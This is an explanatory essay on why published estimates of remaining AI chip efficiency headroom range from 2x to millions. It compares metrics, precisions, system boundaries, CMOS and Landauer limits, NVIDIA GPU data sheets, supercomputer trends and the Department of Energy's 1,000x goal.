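# Why published estimates of remaining AI hardware headroom disagree

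## What an estimate of remaining headroom measures

AI models train and run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), whose speed and energy efficiency have risen for decades. Headroom is the factor by which this hardware could still improve. It matters for forecasting AI because it limits how much more computation a given amount of money or electricity can provide.

Published figures range from about 2x to about 3,000,000x. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) found about 2x left on the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the chip industry's joint forecast, and about 8x before random heat motion disturbs conventional logic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculated roughly 200x for CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all present chips.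 The U.S. Department of Energy's *EES2 Pledge* sets a goal of 1,000x by 2040. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates about 3,000,000x.

An estimate of remaining headroom is the value that some hardware metric could reach, divided by its value on a baseline chip. Whoever calculates it must choose the metric, the baseline, the precision of the arithmetic, the system boundary (which parts of the computer count) and the technologies that the future hardware may use. Different choices give different estimates, even when people agree about the physics.

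Estimates of headroom depend on the baseline, which is easy to overlook. Ho and colleagues start from NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU that performs about 1.4 × 10¹² floating-point operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Forethought starts from 10¹³ for current chips. The same ceiling therefore leaves about seven times as much headroom above the H100 as above Forethought's baseline. Baselines also go out of date, because more efficient chips leave less headroom below a fixed ceiling.

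### The metrics

Device engineers usually work with energy per switching, the energy lost when one logic gate and the wire it drives change state. The 2x and 8x figures use this measure. People who buy or use AI chips care more about floating-point operations per joule (FLOP/J), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/J depends on both the energy per switching and the number of switchings per operation, so a chip design that needs fewer switchings can raise FLOP/J with the same transistors.

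The difference is large in practice. Frank and Edwards compared two supercomputers that each once led the world ranking, ASCI Red from 1997 and Frontier from 2022. Operations per joule rose about 41,600-fold between them. Gate energy fell only about 200-fold over the same period, and Frank and Edwards attribute the remaining factor of about 208 to system architecture. A 1997 forecast of supercomputer efficiency based only on transistors would have missed half of the progress, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs), even if it was right about the transistors.

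Peak operations per second per chip, the main figure on a specification sheet, rises when chips become more efficient, but also when they get bigger or draw more power. Throughput per unit area corrects for size. It equals the power dissipated per square centimetre multiplied by the operations per joule, so once cooling reaches its limit, only better efficiency can raise it. In the IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) chapter, processor throughput rises 14x by 2034 if engineers solve the heat problem and 3.8x if they do not.

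Operations per dollar accounts for price as well as performance. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, so it provides about 37 times the performance per dollar. This metric can change without any engineering progress, because the price includes the seller's margin. Epoch AI uses what customers pay for NVIDIA's chips but what Google pays its manufacturing partners for its own, which makes Google's chips look comparatively cheap.

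All of these count arithmetic, which is only a proxy for useful output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 put one year's growth in total capacity at 2.6x measured in 8-bit operations and at 4.6x measured by how much work the chips can do running AI agents.

An invented example shows how much the metrics can differ for a single product. Suppose an old chip performs one quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second on 16-bit numbers, draws 500 watts and costs $20,000. Its successor performs five quadrillion on 16-bit numbers, or ten quadrillion on 8-bit numbers, which the old chip did not support. It draws 1,250 watts and costs $50,000. With either chip, the memory, host computer and cooling need another 500 watts for every quadrillion 16-bit operations per second.

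| Metric | Old chip | New chip | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second, smallest format supported | 1 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion | 10x |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 1 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion | 5x |
| 16-bit operations per joule, chip only | 2 trillion | 4 trillion | 2x |
| 16-bit operations per second per dollar | 50 billion | 100 billion | 2x |
| 16-bit operations per joule, whole system | 1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3x |

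The tenfold gain is the product of a factor of 2 from shorter numbers, 2.5 from more power and 2 from better efficiency. A marketing department would advertise the first row, but the third is more useful for judging how much closer the chip has come to a physical limit on energy.

### Number formats

A floating-point format stores a number as a sign, some digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4, so an FP4 number can take at most 16 values. Neural networks work fairly well with such coarse arithmetic, and Ho and colleagues cite proposals for training them with 4-bit numbers.

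Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less energy because a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which means 16 pairs of bits for two 4-bit numbers and 256 for two 16-bit numbers. On this reasoning, Ho and colleagues count one FP16 operation as equal to 16 FP4 operations. Their best estimate of the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at FP4. Dividing that directly by the H100's FP16 figure would give a headroom of about 3,400x, but converting it to FP16 first gives 207x.

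Another conversion, used by Epoch AI, multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits, so one FP16 operation counts as four FP4 operations instead of 16. Actual products match or exceed this fourfold ratio. The Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL72* performs four times as many operations per second at FP4 as at FP16, and the newer Rubin GPU in NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72* performs almost nine times as many. The improvement from Blackwell to Rubin is therefore 1.6x at FP16 but 3.5x at FP8 or FP4.

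Even those ratios take some care to extract, because many of NVIDIA's peak rates assume sparsity, meaning that the chip skips multiplications by zero in a model that contains enough zeros. According to a footnote for NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72*, every rate for the chip's matrix units assumes sparsity unless the table notes otherwise. Blackwell's listed FP16 rate works out at 5 quadrillion operations per second per GPU with sparsity, while Rubin's is 4 quadrillion without it. Rubin is 60% faster when both chips are compared without sparsity, although the listed rates make it look 20% slower.

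### The system boundary

A figure for energy or performance can cover the arithmetic unit alone, the chip, the chip with its memory, a rack of machines or an entire data centre. The choice matters because moving data between these parts can take far more energy than computing with it. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for one FP16 operation and about 5,000 femtojoules for reading a single bit from external memory, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations on it. Chips reduce this energy use by reusing each number many times, but an estimate that covers only the arithmetic unit omits the energy used to move data.

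A wider measurement boundary also includes idle machines and cooling. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.10 watt-hours under the narrow boundary common in earlier studies, which mostly count the active AI chips. The figure rose to 0.24 watt-hours when host computers, idle reserve machines and data centre overhead were included. The paper also notes that two outside measurements of one open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differ sixfold.

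Comparing efficiency figures that cover different equipment or use different precisions can hide progress or exaggerate it. NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a total FP16 rate of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J for the whole site. That is only 1.1 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which covers the GPU alone. At FP4 the same site reaches 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, ten times the H100's FP16 figure. Neither ratio fairly measures the progress between the two chips, because both compare a whole site with a single GPU, and the second also compares FP4 with FP16.

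### How a CMOS gate uses energy

Most physical arguments about headroom start from the energy it takes to switch one small circuit. CMOS logic holds each 0 or 1 as a voltage on the capacitance of the transistors that a gate drives and the wire leading to them. To write a 1, a transistor connects this capacitance C to the power supply at voltage V, and a charge of CV flows in. The supply delivers CV² of energy, half of which becomes heat as the capacitance charges. The other half is stored on the capacitance until the gate switches back to 0, when the charge drains to ground and this energy becomes heat too. A full cycle therefore dissipates CV², or ½CV² for each change of state.

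The formula explains why wires matter so much. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues found that this value hardly changed in the industry's roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, roughly today's supply voltage, sending a 1 and then a 0 down one millimetre of wire uses about 100 femtojoules, or two thirds of the energy of an FP16 operation.

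It also explains the rapid progress of earlier decades. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter. Chipmakers used to lower the voltage in step with the transistor's dimensions, a practice called Dennard scaling. Reducing both by a factor of 1.4 doubled the number of transistors per unit area and cut the energy of each switching by a factor of about 2.8, since both C and V fell.

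Alon (2015), in *Energy efficiency limits of digital circuits based on CMOS transistors*, attributes the end of this practice in the early 2000s to the thermal voltage, kT/q, which does not shrink with the transistor. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron; at room temperature the thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts. Some current leaks through a transistor even below the threshold voltage at which it turns on. At best, this leakage falls tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold, a rate set by the thermal voltage. Lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts therefore raises the leakage about a hundredfold.

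Designers could ignore this until leakage stopped being negligible. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would waste 520 watts if each leaked 10 nanoamperes, as some older designs did. Fin-shaped transistors have since cut leakage by orders of magnitude, but leakage still rises exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. This limits how far the threshold can be lowered, and therefore the supply voltage too, because a gate is fast only if its supply voltage is well above the threshold.

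### The Landauer limit

A more general bound applies to any technology that discards information. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Slides for the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021) give this value along with 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per bit for a processor, some 2,000 times more. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for the limit, which is kT without the ln 2. The slip is harmless given their wide ranges.)

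The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because it turns two bits into one, and its output doesn't always determine its inputs. Reversible computing keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so the limit sets no minimum energy loss for those steps.

Conventional logic cannot get close to the Landauer limit because its signals have to stand out from thermal noise. The chance that random heat motion supplies an energy E falls as e^(−E/kT). At the limit, E = kT ln 2, that chance is one half, which is too high to store a bit reliably. At 40 kT it is about four in 10¹⁸, and a chip with tens of billions of transistors, each able to switch a billion times a second, needs a chance about that low or lower. Ho and colleagues allow one to two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit for reliability.

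Converting a limit per bit into a limit per operation also requires an assumption about how many bit erasures or transistor switchings each operation needs. Forethought assumes about ten erased bits for an 8-bit operation, while Ho and colleagues assume at least 30 transistor switchings for a 4-bit one.

### Projections, targets and ceilings

A projection is what someone expects hardware to achieve by a given date, and a target is what someone aims for by a given date. A ceiling is what hardware cannot exceed under stated assumptions, and it has no date.

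The IRDS roadmap chapter gives both a target and a projection for reductions in energy per switching event. The target is a reduction of over 30% with each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, and the projection is about 11%. Over the five steps between 2020 and 2034, the target compounds to about 6x and the projection to 1.8x. The U.S. Department of Energy goal is also a target, based on a desired pace of one doubling every two years for two decades, which gives a factor of 1,024.

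Estimates of the ceiling are themselves uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that improvement stops before 207x, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. They also exclude reversible logic from the start, whereas Forethought lets hardware approach the Landauer limit without addressing who would build it or how.

A low projection and a high ceiling can both be right. The roadmap covers what factories can make in volume over about 15 years. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) contrasts the near-term focus of the roadmap's predecessor with limits that come from energy, space and heat. If efficiency doubles by the late 2030s and the ceiling is at 200x, the industry will have covered only a small part of the distance. Cost or a switch to another technology may keep it from ever covering the rest, but the ceiling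 would still be correct.

The 1,000x goal exceeds the 200x ceiling but does not necessarily contradict it, because the pledge explicitly calls for innovations beyond Moore's Law (the regular doubling of transistors per chip), while the 200x calculation covers only CMOS that turns its switching energy into heat. The 8x and 200x figures look most like a real dispute, since both are ceilings for conventional CMOS, but the first concerns the energy of a logic signal and the second that of a complete floating-point operation.

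## The record of AI chips already sold

The strongest argument for large headroom is how much AI chips have already improved. NVIDIA's K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and about a decade later the H100 performed 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, splits this thousandfold gain into four factors.

| Source of the gain | What changed | Factor |
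|---|---|---|
| Number format | From 32 bits to 8 | about 16x |
| Specialised instructions | One instruction starts many operations | about 12.5x |
| Manufacturing process | From 28 nm to 5 nm | about 2.5x |
| Sparsity | The chip skips some multiplications by zero | about 2x |

The comparison sets a K20X figure for 32-bit numbers, without sparsity, against an H100 figure for 8-bit numbers that assumes sparsity. It is also per chip and doesn't adjust for power draw. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) records a November 2024 workshop at which Dally raised the per-chip gain since 2012 to 5,000x. He put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250x, and the remaining factor of four comes from higher power draw.

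Dally's four factors multiply to exactly 1,000, which leaves no separate factor for growth in chip size or power use, so the four must already include some of that growth. Data sheets support a different breakdown. According to a table of chips from Epoch AI, ordinary 32-bit throughput rose 17x between the K20X and the H100. The H100's matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, add another 7.3x using TF32, a format that keeps 19 of the 32 bits. Moving to 16 bits, moving to 8 bits and using sparsity each double the rate again. The product is again about 1,000, but the share of each cause is different, so Dally's factors are best read as one reasonable way to divide the gain among its causes.

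### Instructions, manufacturing and sparsity

Specialised instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a processor calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) on an old 45 nm process. An instruction for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic, so 95% of its energy is overhead. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so the same overhead is only 21% of its energy. Each unit of arithmetic then uses about a sixteenth as much energy.

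Nobody can repeat this gain, because there is hardly any overhead left to remove. Dally said at the workshop that overhead was below 10%, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by at most 1.1x. Stanford's John Hennessy similarly reports in his slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that control circuits take up 30% of a conventional processor core but only 2% of Google's TPU v2, an AI chip. He concludes that the easy gains from specialised chips are "largely harvested".

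Better manufacturing contributed only 2.5x over four process generations, so even repeating that gain would add little. Dally said at the workshop that smaller transistors and newer process nodes were unlikely to improve efficiency further. The IRDS projection of a 1.8x reduction in switching energy by 2034 is slightly more optimistic. Hennessy says that the time between process nodes is growing and that on-chip memory now shrinks more slowly than logic.

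Sparsity looks more promising, at least in theory. The A100 and H100 use a fixed pattern in which two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are zero. Developers remove the least important weights and retrain the model, and the chip then skips the zeros, which doubles its peak rate. Keeping only one weight in four could double the rate again. Dally expects the next round of efficiency gains to come mainly from sparsity, including zeros among the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, but says that building effective hardware for this needs more research.

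NVIDIA's recent products do not yet support his view. On Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version of the Blackwell GPU, sparsity raises the peak FP4 rate from 15 to 20 quadrillion operations per second, a gain of a third instead of a doubling. Developers can use this higher rate only if their models still work with half the weights removed.

### How much a shorter number saves

Number format is the largest of Dally's factors, at 16x. That is the square of the fourfold reduction from 32 bits to 8, the saving one would expect from multiplier circuits. Measured energies for multiplication itself give a similar ratio of 15.5, with 3.1 picojoules to multiply two 32-bit integers and 0.2 to multiply two 8-bit integers on the 45 nm process.

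Shorter numbers save less energy in other parts of the chip. Adding two 32-bit integers takes about three times as much energy as adding two 8-bit integers. For floating-point numbers, a multiplication followed by an addition takes 4.6 picojoules at 32 bits and 1.5 at 16 bits, so halving the length cuts the energy by a factor of 3.1. Storing or moving a number takes energy roughly in proportion to its bits. For a whole chip, each halving should therefore cut the energy by a factor of between two and four.

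The table shows the peak rates, without sparsity, of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs in quadrillions of operations per second. The Blackwell rows are for the versions in the GB200 and GB300 systems.

| GPU | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Gain from FP16 to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | none | none |
| Blackwell | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 4x |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 6x |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.75x |

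The H100 and the original Blackwell gain a factor of two with each halving of bit width, less than the quadratic saving would allow. The older A100 did too. In slides that Dally prepared in 2022 for OC ACM, its efficiency doubles from 3.12 to 6.24 trillion operations per joule when 4-bit integers replace 8-bit ones. Doubling is convenient for designers because memory and wiring that deliver one 16-bit number can deliver two 8-bit numbers.

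Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 flagship, doesn't fit the pattern. Its rate rises 4.4x from FP16 to FP8, more than even the quadratic rule predicts, and then only 2x from FP8 to FP4. Multiplier physics can't explain this uneven rise. The likely reason is that NVIDIA gave 16-bit arithmetic a small share of the chip because its customers now do most of their work in shorter formats.

The same choice is more extreme in integer arithmetic. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduces specifications that list Rubin at 0.25 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and 17.5 quadrillion on 8-bit floating-point numbers, a seventyfold difference between formats of the same length. NVIDIA had already made this trade in Blackwell Ultra, which gained 50% in FP4 throughput on an unchanged manufacturing process but lost most of its 8-bit integer and 64-bit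 performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

A ratio from a data sheet therefore reflects both NVIDIA's design choices and the savings from using shorter numbers, which complicates converting any ceiling from one precision to another. Rubin's ratio of 8.75 falls between the fourfold and sixteenfold conversions described earlier, but it doesn't show that either is right.

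### Accuracy at four bits

Shorter numbers count as progress only if models still work with them. A 4-bit format has only 16 values, and their spacing greatly affects the rounding error. Integers are evenly spaced, so 1.5 is rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally's slides compare this with a logarithmic format, in which each value is a constant multiple of the last and the worst error is 9%. For an unsigned 4-bit floating-point format, the worst error is 13%.

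Scaling also helps, because the numbers in one part of a model may be tiny while those in another are large, and 16 values cannot cover both ranges well. Dally and his colleagues give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 values fit the group's range. This scaling added only 0.8% to the energy used by their test chip. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, each effectively takes 4.5 bits.

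Designers must also decide how to handle rare large values. Stretching the range to include them wastes most of the 16 values on numbers that hardly ever occur. Cutting the range short makes the common numbers more accurate but distorts the extremes. Dally's method picks the cut-off that minimises the total error from both causes.

Results for running trained models at 4 bits are good. Dally reports negligible accuracy loss on BERT, an older language model, and told the workshop that NVIDIA's chips run inference without losing accuracy. But BERT is far smaller than current models, and the broader claim comes from the company that sells the chips.

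Reducing precision is harder in training, as Dally said in 2024. Training consists of a very large number of small corrections, and coarse rounding can erase them. NVIDIA has since started to advertise 4-bit training, and lists Rubin at 35 quadrillion FP4 operations per second for training and 50 quadrillion for inference. This shows that the company expects customers to train with 4-bit numbers, but throughput doesn't measure the quality of the resulting models.

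Few halvings of number size remain, whatever the answer for training. The industry has gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and at most two more are possible, to 2 bits (four possible values) and then to 1 bit (two values). With each halving, a shared scale factor takes up a larger share of the storage. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, there is little or no room to shrink the formats further. Dally described number formats and complex instructions together as "largely mined out", although he listed number representation among the areas with some potential.

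### Efficiency at a fixed precision

Comparing chips at the same precision excludes the largest one-off gain, which comes from moving to lower precision. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the FLOP/J of leading chips doubles about every two years. At 16-bit precision, the most efficient chip at the time was Meta's MTIA, with up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/J, or 1.5 times the H100's figure.

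Epoch AI's other figures are lower. Its November 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning, or 26% a year. According to the overview, the B200, a Blackwell GPU from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which is an increase of 32% a year. Over a decade, 26% a year compounds to 10x and 40% a year to 29x.

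The choice of precision matters even more for NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), citing figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that FP8 throughput per watt rose 47% from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. FP8 throughput per chip rose 3.5x from Blackwell to Rubin, so power per chip must have risen about 1.9x, to roughly 2,300 watts. FP16 throughput per chip rose only 1.6x, so Rubin performs about 16% fewer 16-bit operations per joule than Blackwell.

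The next table compares five GPUs by their peak trillions of operations per joule, without sparsity and counting only the GPU package. The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit figures are for integers, and Rubin's figures use the power estimate above.

| GPU | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | none |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
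| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

At 16 bits, efficiency peaked with the first Blackwell and has fallen since. It rose only 2.2x in the six years from the A100 to Rubin, or about 14% a year. At both 8 bits and 4 bits, it rose 4.9x, or about 30% a year. Moving from 16-bit arithmetic on an A100 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin would raise efficiency almost 20x.

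The 8-bit and 4-bit columns are the better guide to what engineers can still achieve, since NVIDIA now focuses on those formats. But part of the improvement in these columns comes from reassigning chip area from one format to another. Blackwell Ultra uses the same manufacturing process as the original Blackwell, yet its FP4 efficiency is 29% higher and its 16-bit efficiency is 14% lower. NVIDIA can keep doing this only while other formats still have area to take, and Rubin has little 8-bit integer capacity left.

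### Twenty-five years of supercomputers

Supercomputers provide a longer record at constant precision, because the ranking that ASCI Red and Frontier each led is based on a 64-bit arithmetic test. The slides by Frank and Edwards put ASCI Red at 1.256 million operations per joule in 1997 and Frontier at 52 billion in 2022, the 41,600-fold gain described earlier. Efficiency grew 53% a year, or about 70x per decade, with better devices and better architecture each contributing a little over 8x.

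This is the best evidence that architecture can greatly improve efficiency without using lower-precision numbers. The even split between devices and architecture is less certain. The architectural figure is the total gain divided by the device figure, so any error in the device figure also changes the architectural one. The slides list Frontier's process as "3 nm", but its GPUs were made on a 6 nm process, so its gates probably used more energy than assumed in the slides. If so, devices contributed less than 200x and architecture more than 208x.

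Much of the architectural gain also came from a one-time switch from general-purpose processors, which ASCI Red used, to GPUs, which do most of Frontier's arithmetic. According to Dally's slides, one instruction on an ARM processor core took about 250 picojoules, while the 16-bit addition it might perform needs 0.032, so almost all the energy went into managing the instruction. GPUs spread that overhead over many operations, and matrix instructions have since removed most of what was left.

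Growth has also slowed. Frank and Edwards found that average performance on the supercomputer ranking rose about 460x per decade before 2013 and about 28x per decade afterwards. They suggest that the slowdown happened because processor clock speeds levelled off around 2005 and designers eventually ran out of ways to compensate. These figures describe total performance, which also depends on how much money and power each system gets, so they are only indirect evidence about efficiency.

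### What extrapolation gives

Extrapolating any of these records gives a large estimate of remaining headroom, because a growth rate has no built-in upper limit. The size of the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of record.

| Trend continued | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Dally's per-chip gain, any precision | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
| Supercomputer FLOP/J at 64 bits, 1997 to 2022 | 70x | 5,000x |
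| Epoch AI's 40% a year | 29x | 840x |
| NVIDIA GPUs at 8 bits, 2020 to 2026 | 14x | 200x |
| NVIDIA GPUs at 16 bits, 2020 to 2026 | 4x | 14x |

Three of the five rows describe NVIDIA GPUs, yet their 20-year figures differ by a factor of about 70,000. The top row is the least reliable because its figure includes gains from using more power and depends on number formats continuing to get shorter. Under the quadratic rule, another 16x from shorter formats would require going from 4 bits to 1.

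A more careful method is to estimate how much each of Dally's factors could still improve from Rubin's level. Moving from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers would give 2x to 4x, depending on how much of the quadratic saving a chip achieves. Removing the last instruction overhead would give 1.1x. Better manufacturing might give 1.8x to 2.5x, and greater sparsity might give another 2x. Multiplied together, these gains come to between 8x and 22x. Even this range assumes that models can tolerate 2-bit numbers and many more zeros, which is far from certain.

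This sum covers only the four sources of past gains, and there are others. Dally expects closer packaging of chips to reduce the energy spent on moving data. Lowering the voltage can also save energy. His group's test chip, made on a 5 nm process, reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of the input values were zero, nearly six times Blackwell's peak FP4 figure with sparsity. But the test chip ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, and its slowest clock speed is less than a tenth of its fastest. A GPU that ran this way would need far more silicon for the same throughput. The test chip also covers just 0.153 square millimetres, so its figure leaves out the energy used by most of the other circuitry in a real product.

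### Useful output and the price of a capability

Measures of useful output have risen faster than FLOP/J. *MLPerf* is a set of standard tests that time how long computers take to train or run particular models. According to *MLPerf Power* (2024), performance on one of these tests has risen 32-fold since 2018 through improvements in hardware, algorithms and software. Dally's slides show that results on NVIDIA's chips improved by up to 6.7x over two and a half years, and that up to 2.5x of this came from better software on the same A100 hardware.

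NVIDIA claims much larger gains. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports a millionfold increase in inference throughput per megawatt over six generations of chips, including up to 50x from Hopper to Blackwell on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Higher peak arithmetic efficiency accounts for only about 2.9x of that 50x, since FP8 operations per joule rose 1.47x and switching to FP4 doubled this. The remaining 17x must come from other sources, such as faster memory, faster links between chips, better software and the choice of test conditions. Because 50x is the maximum reported gain, a typical customer should expect less.

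These gains benefit whoever runs the model, but they come partly from fixing earlier systems' poor use of their arithmetic units. That source of improvement is limited, because a chip can't exceed 100% of its own peak rate. A forecaster who multiplied a 50x gain in throughput by a ceiling on FLOP/J would count some of the improvement twice.

The price of a given AI capability falls even faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work that found annual declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

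Hardware accounts for a small part of the fall in the price of AI capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If capability gets 13 times cheaper each year and hardware provides a factor of 1.49, everything else must provide a factor of almost 9. Measured in orders of magnitude, hardware contributes about a sixth of the decline. The rest comes from sources such as smaller models that match larger ones, more efficient software and lower profit margins. All of these could continue after chips stop improving, and none of them raises the number of operations a chip can perform per joule.

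## Efficiency targets set by companies and governments

A target is weaker evidence of headroom than a projection, because whoever sets it need not expect to meet it. A government may aim far above the likely outcome to encourage effort, while a company may choose a number it is confident of beating. In the IRDS chapter, for example, the target for energy savings per process node is almost three times the projection. A target is useful as evidence only if the reader knows how it was chosen.

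### The Department of Energy's thousandfold goal

In January 2022, the U.S. Department of Energy announced a goal of making microelectronics 1,000 times more energy-efficient within 20 years, under a programme called Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2). Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, explain that the goal copies the pace of Dennard scaling, one doubling every two years. Ten doublings over 20 years give a factor of 1,024. This calculation uses no physical limit or estimate of what any particular device could achieve.

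The department also chose the goal to keep computing's electricity use from growing much faster than the world's energy supply. The goal allows for "20 years or less" because faster growth in demand might call for a shorter doubling time. Physical limits don't depend on demand, so a target that gets steeper when demand rises reflects how much improvement is needed. The department's documents also give different end dates, from 2040 to 2043, and at this pace three extra years would improve efficiency by another factor of 2.8.

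Kaarsberg and Shankar's draft roadmap of August 2024 lists 55 technologies and divides the work by layer and period, but doesn't assign each layer a share of the 1,000x.

| Layer | Technologies | Main period | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and devices | 12 | Medium term | Carbon nanotube transistors, magnetic memory |
| Circuits and architectures | 16 | Near term | Computing inside memory, brain-inspired circuits |
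| Packaging | 19 | Near term | Stacked chips, optical links |
| Algorithms and software | 8 | All periods, especially long term | More efficient learning algorithms, better compilers |

For each technology, working groups estimated an efficiency gain and the number of years until it reaches level 6 on a standard technical readiness scale, which roughly means a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Multiplying these gains together would be misleading because each one compares a technology with whatever it would replace. One entry may concern the energy of a memory access and another the energy of switching a transistor. Some entries also overlap, such as the same stacked memory, which appears under both circuits and packaging. The groups' first estimates came from volunteers at monthly meetings, and Kaarsberg and Shankar describe them as approximate numbers that mostly showed a need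 for deeper analysis.

The gains listed for new transistors are small compared with 1,000x. Transistors made from sheets a few atoms thick would improve efficiency by about 1.2x, based on a comparison by the Belgian research centre IMEC that found 18% less capacitance and 22% more current. Carbon nanotube transistors would use 0.2 picojoules per clock cycle instead of 0.6, a gain of 3x. This gain is limited because the first nanotube chips would keep today's metal wires, where most of the energy is lost.

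A much larger figure for nanotubes comes from N3XT, a 2015 proposal to stack layers of logic and memory on one chip. Its designers calculated a 1,000x improvement in the energy-delay product, which is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. A chip that uses 32 times less energy per task and runs 32 times faster improves by about 1,000x on this measure, but its gain in operations per joule is only 32x. The N3XT figure is easy to mistake for a 1,000x gain in operations per joule.

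Much of the plan depends on hardware that nobody has demonstrated at scale, and nanotube logic is another example. About a third of nanotubes grown without special control conduct like metals and can't switch off. To compete with 2 nm silicon, nanotube logic needs fewer than one metallic tube in a million. Sorting methods have reached purity above 99.99%, which could still leave almost one metallic tube in 10,000. Kaarsberg and Shankar nonetheless expect nanotube logic to reach readiness level 6 in three to five years.

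The later part of the goal is more speculative. Kaarsberg and Shankar write that quantum and nature-inspired devices will be critical for advances from 100x to 1,000x, and that reaching 1,000x will most likely require designing software and hardware together. Some of the improvement would then come from programs that need less computation, which isn't hardware headroom.

More than 65 organisations have signed the EES2 pledge, including AMD, Intel, Micron, Google, Microsoft, IBM, national laboratories and universities. The roadmap's list of participants includes neither NVIDIA nor TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips. An earlier version of the pledge, published by SLAC, a national laboratory that works on the programme, commits signatories to documenting past gains, publicising opportunities and taking part in the roadmap, but not to achieving any particular gain. A signatory could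 improve its chips by only 10x over 20 years and still keep the pledge, so the long list of signatories adds little evidence that 1,000x is feasible.

Some of the people who drew up the list also stood to benefit from it. The circuits list includes an entry for "Metis SRAM", and one of the circuits group's two chairs came from Metis Microsystems. Companies that make nanotubes or nanotube memory also took part. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, since the people who know most about a new device are often trying to sell it, but they are a reason to treat the efficiency gains listed for individual technologies as optimistic.

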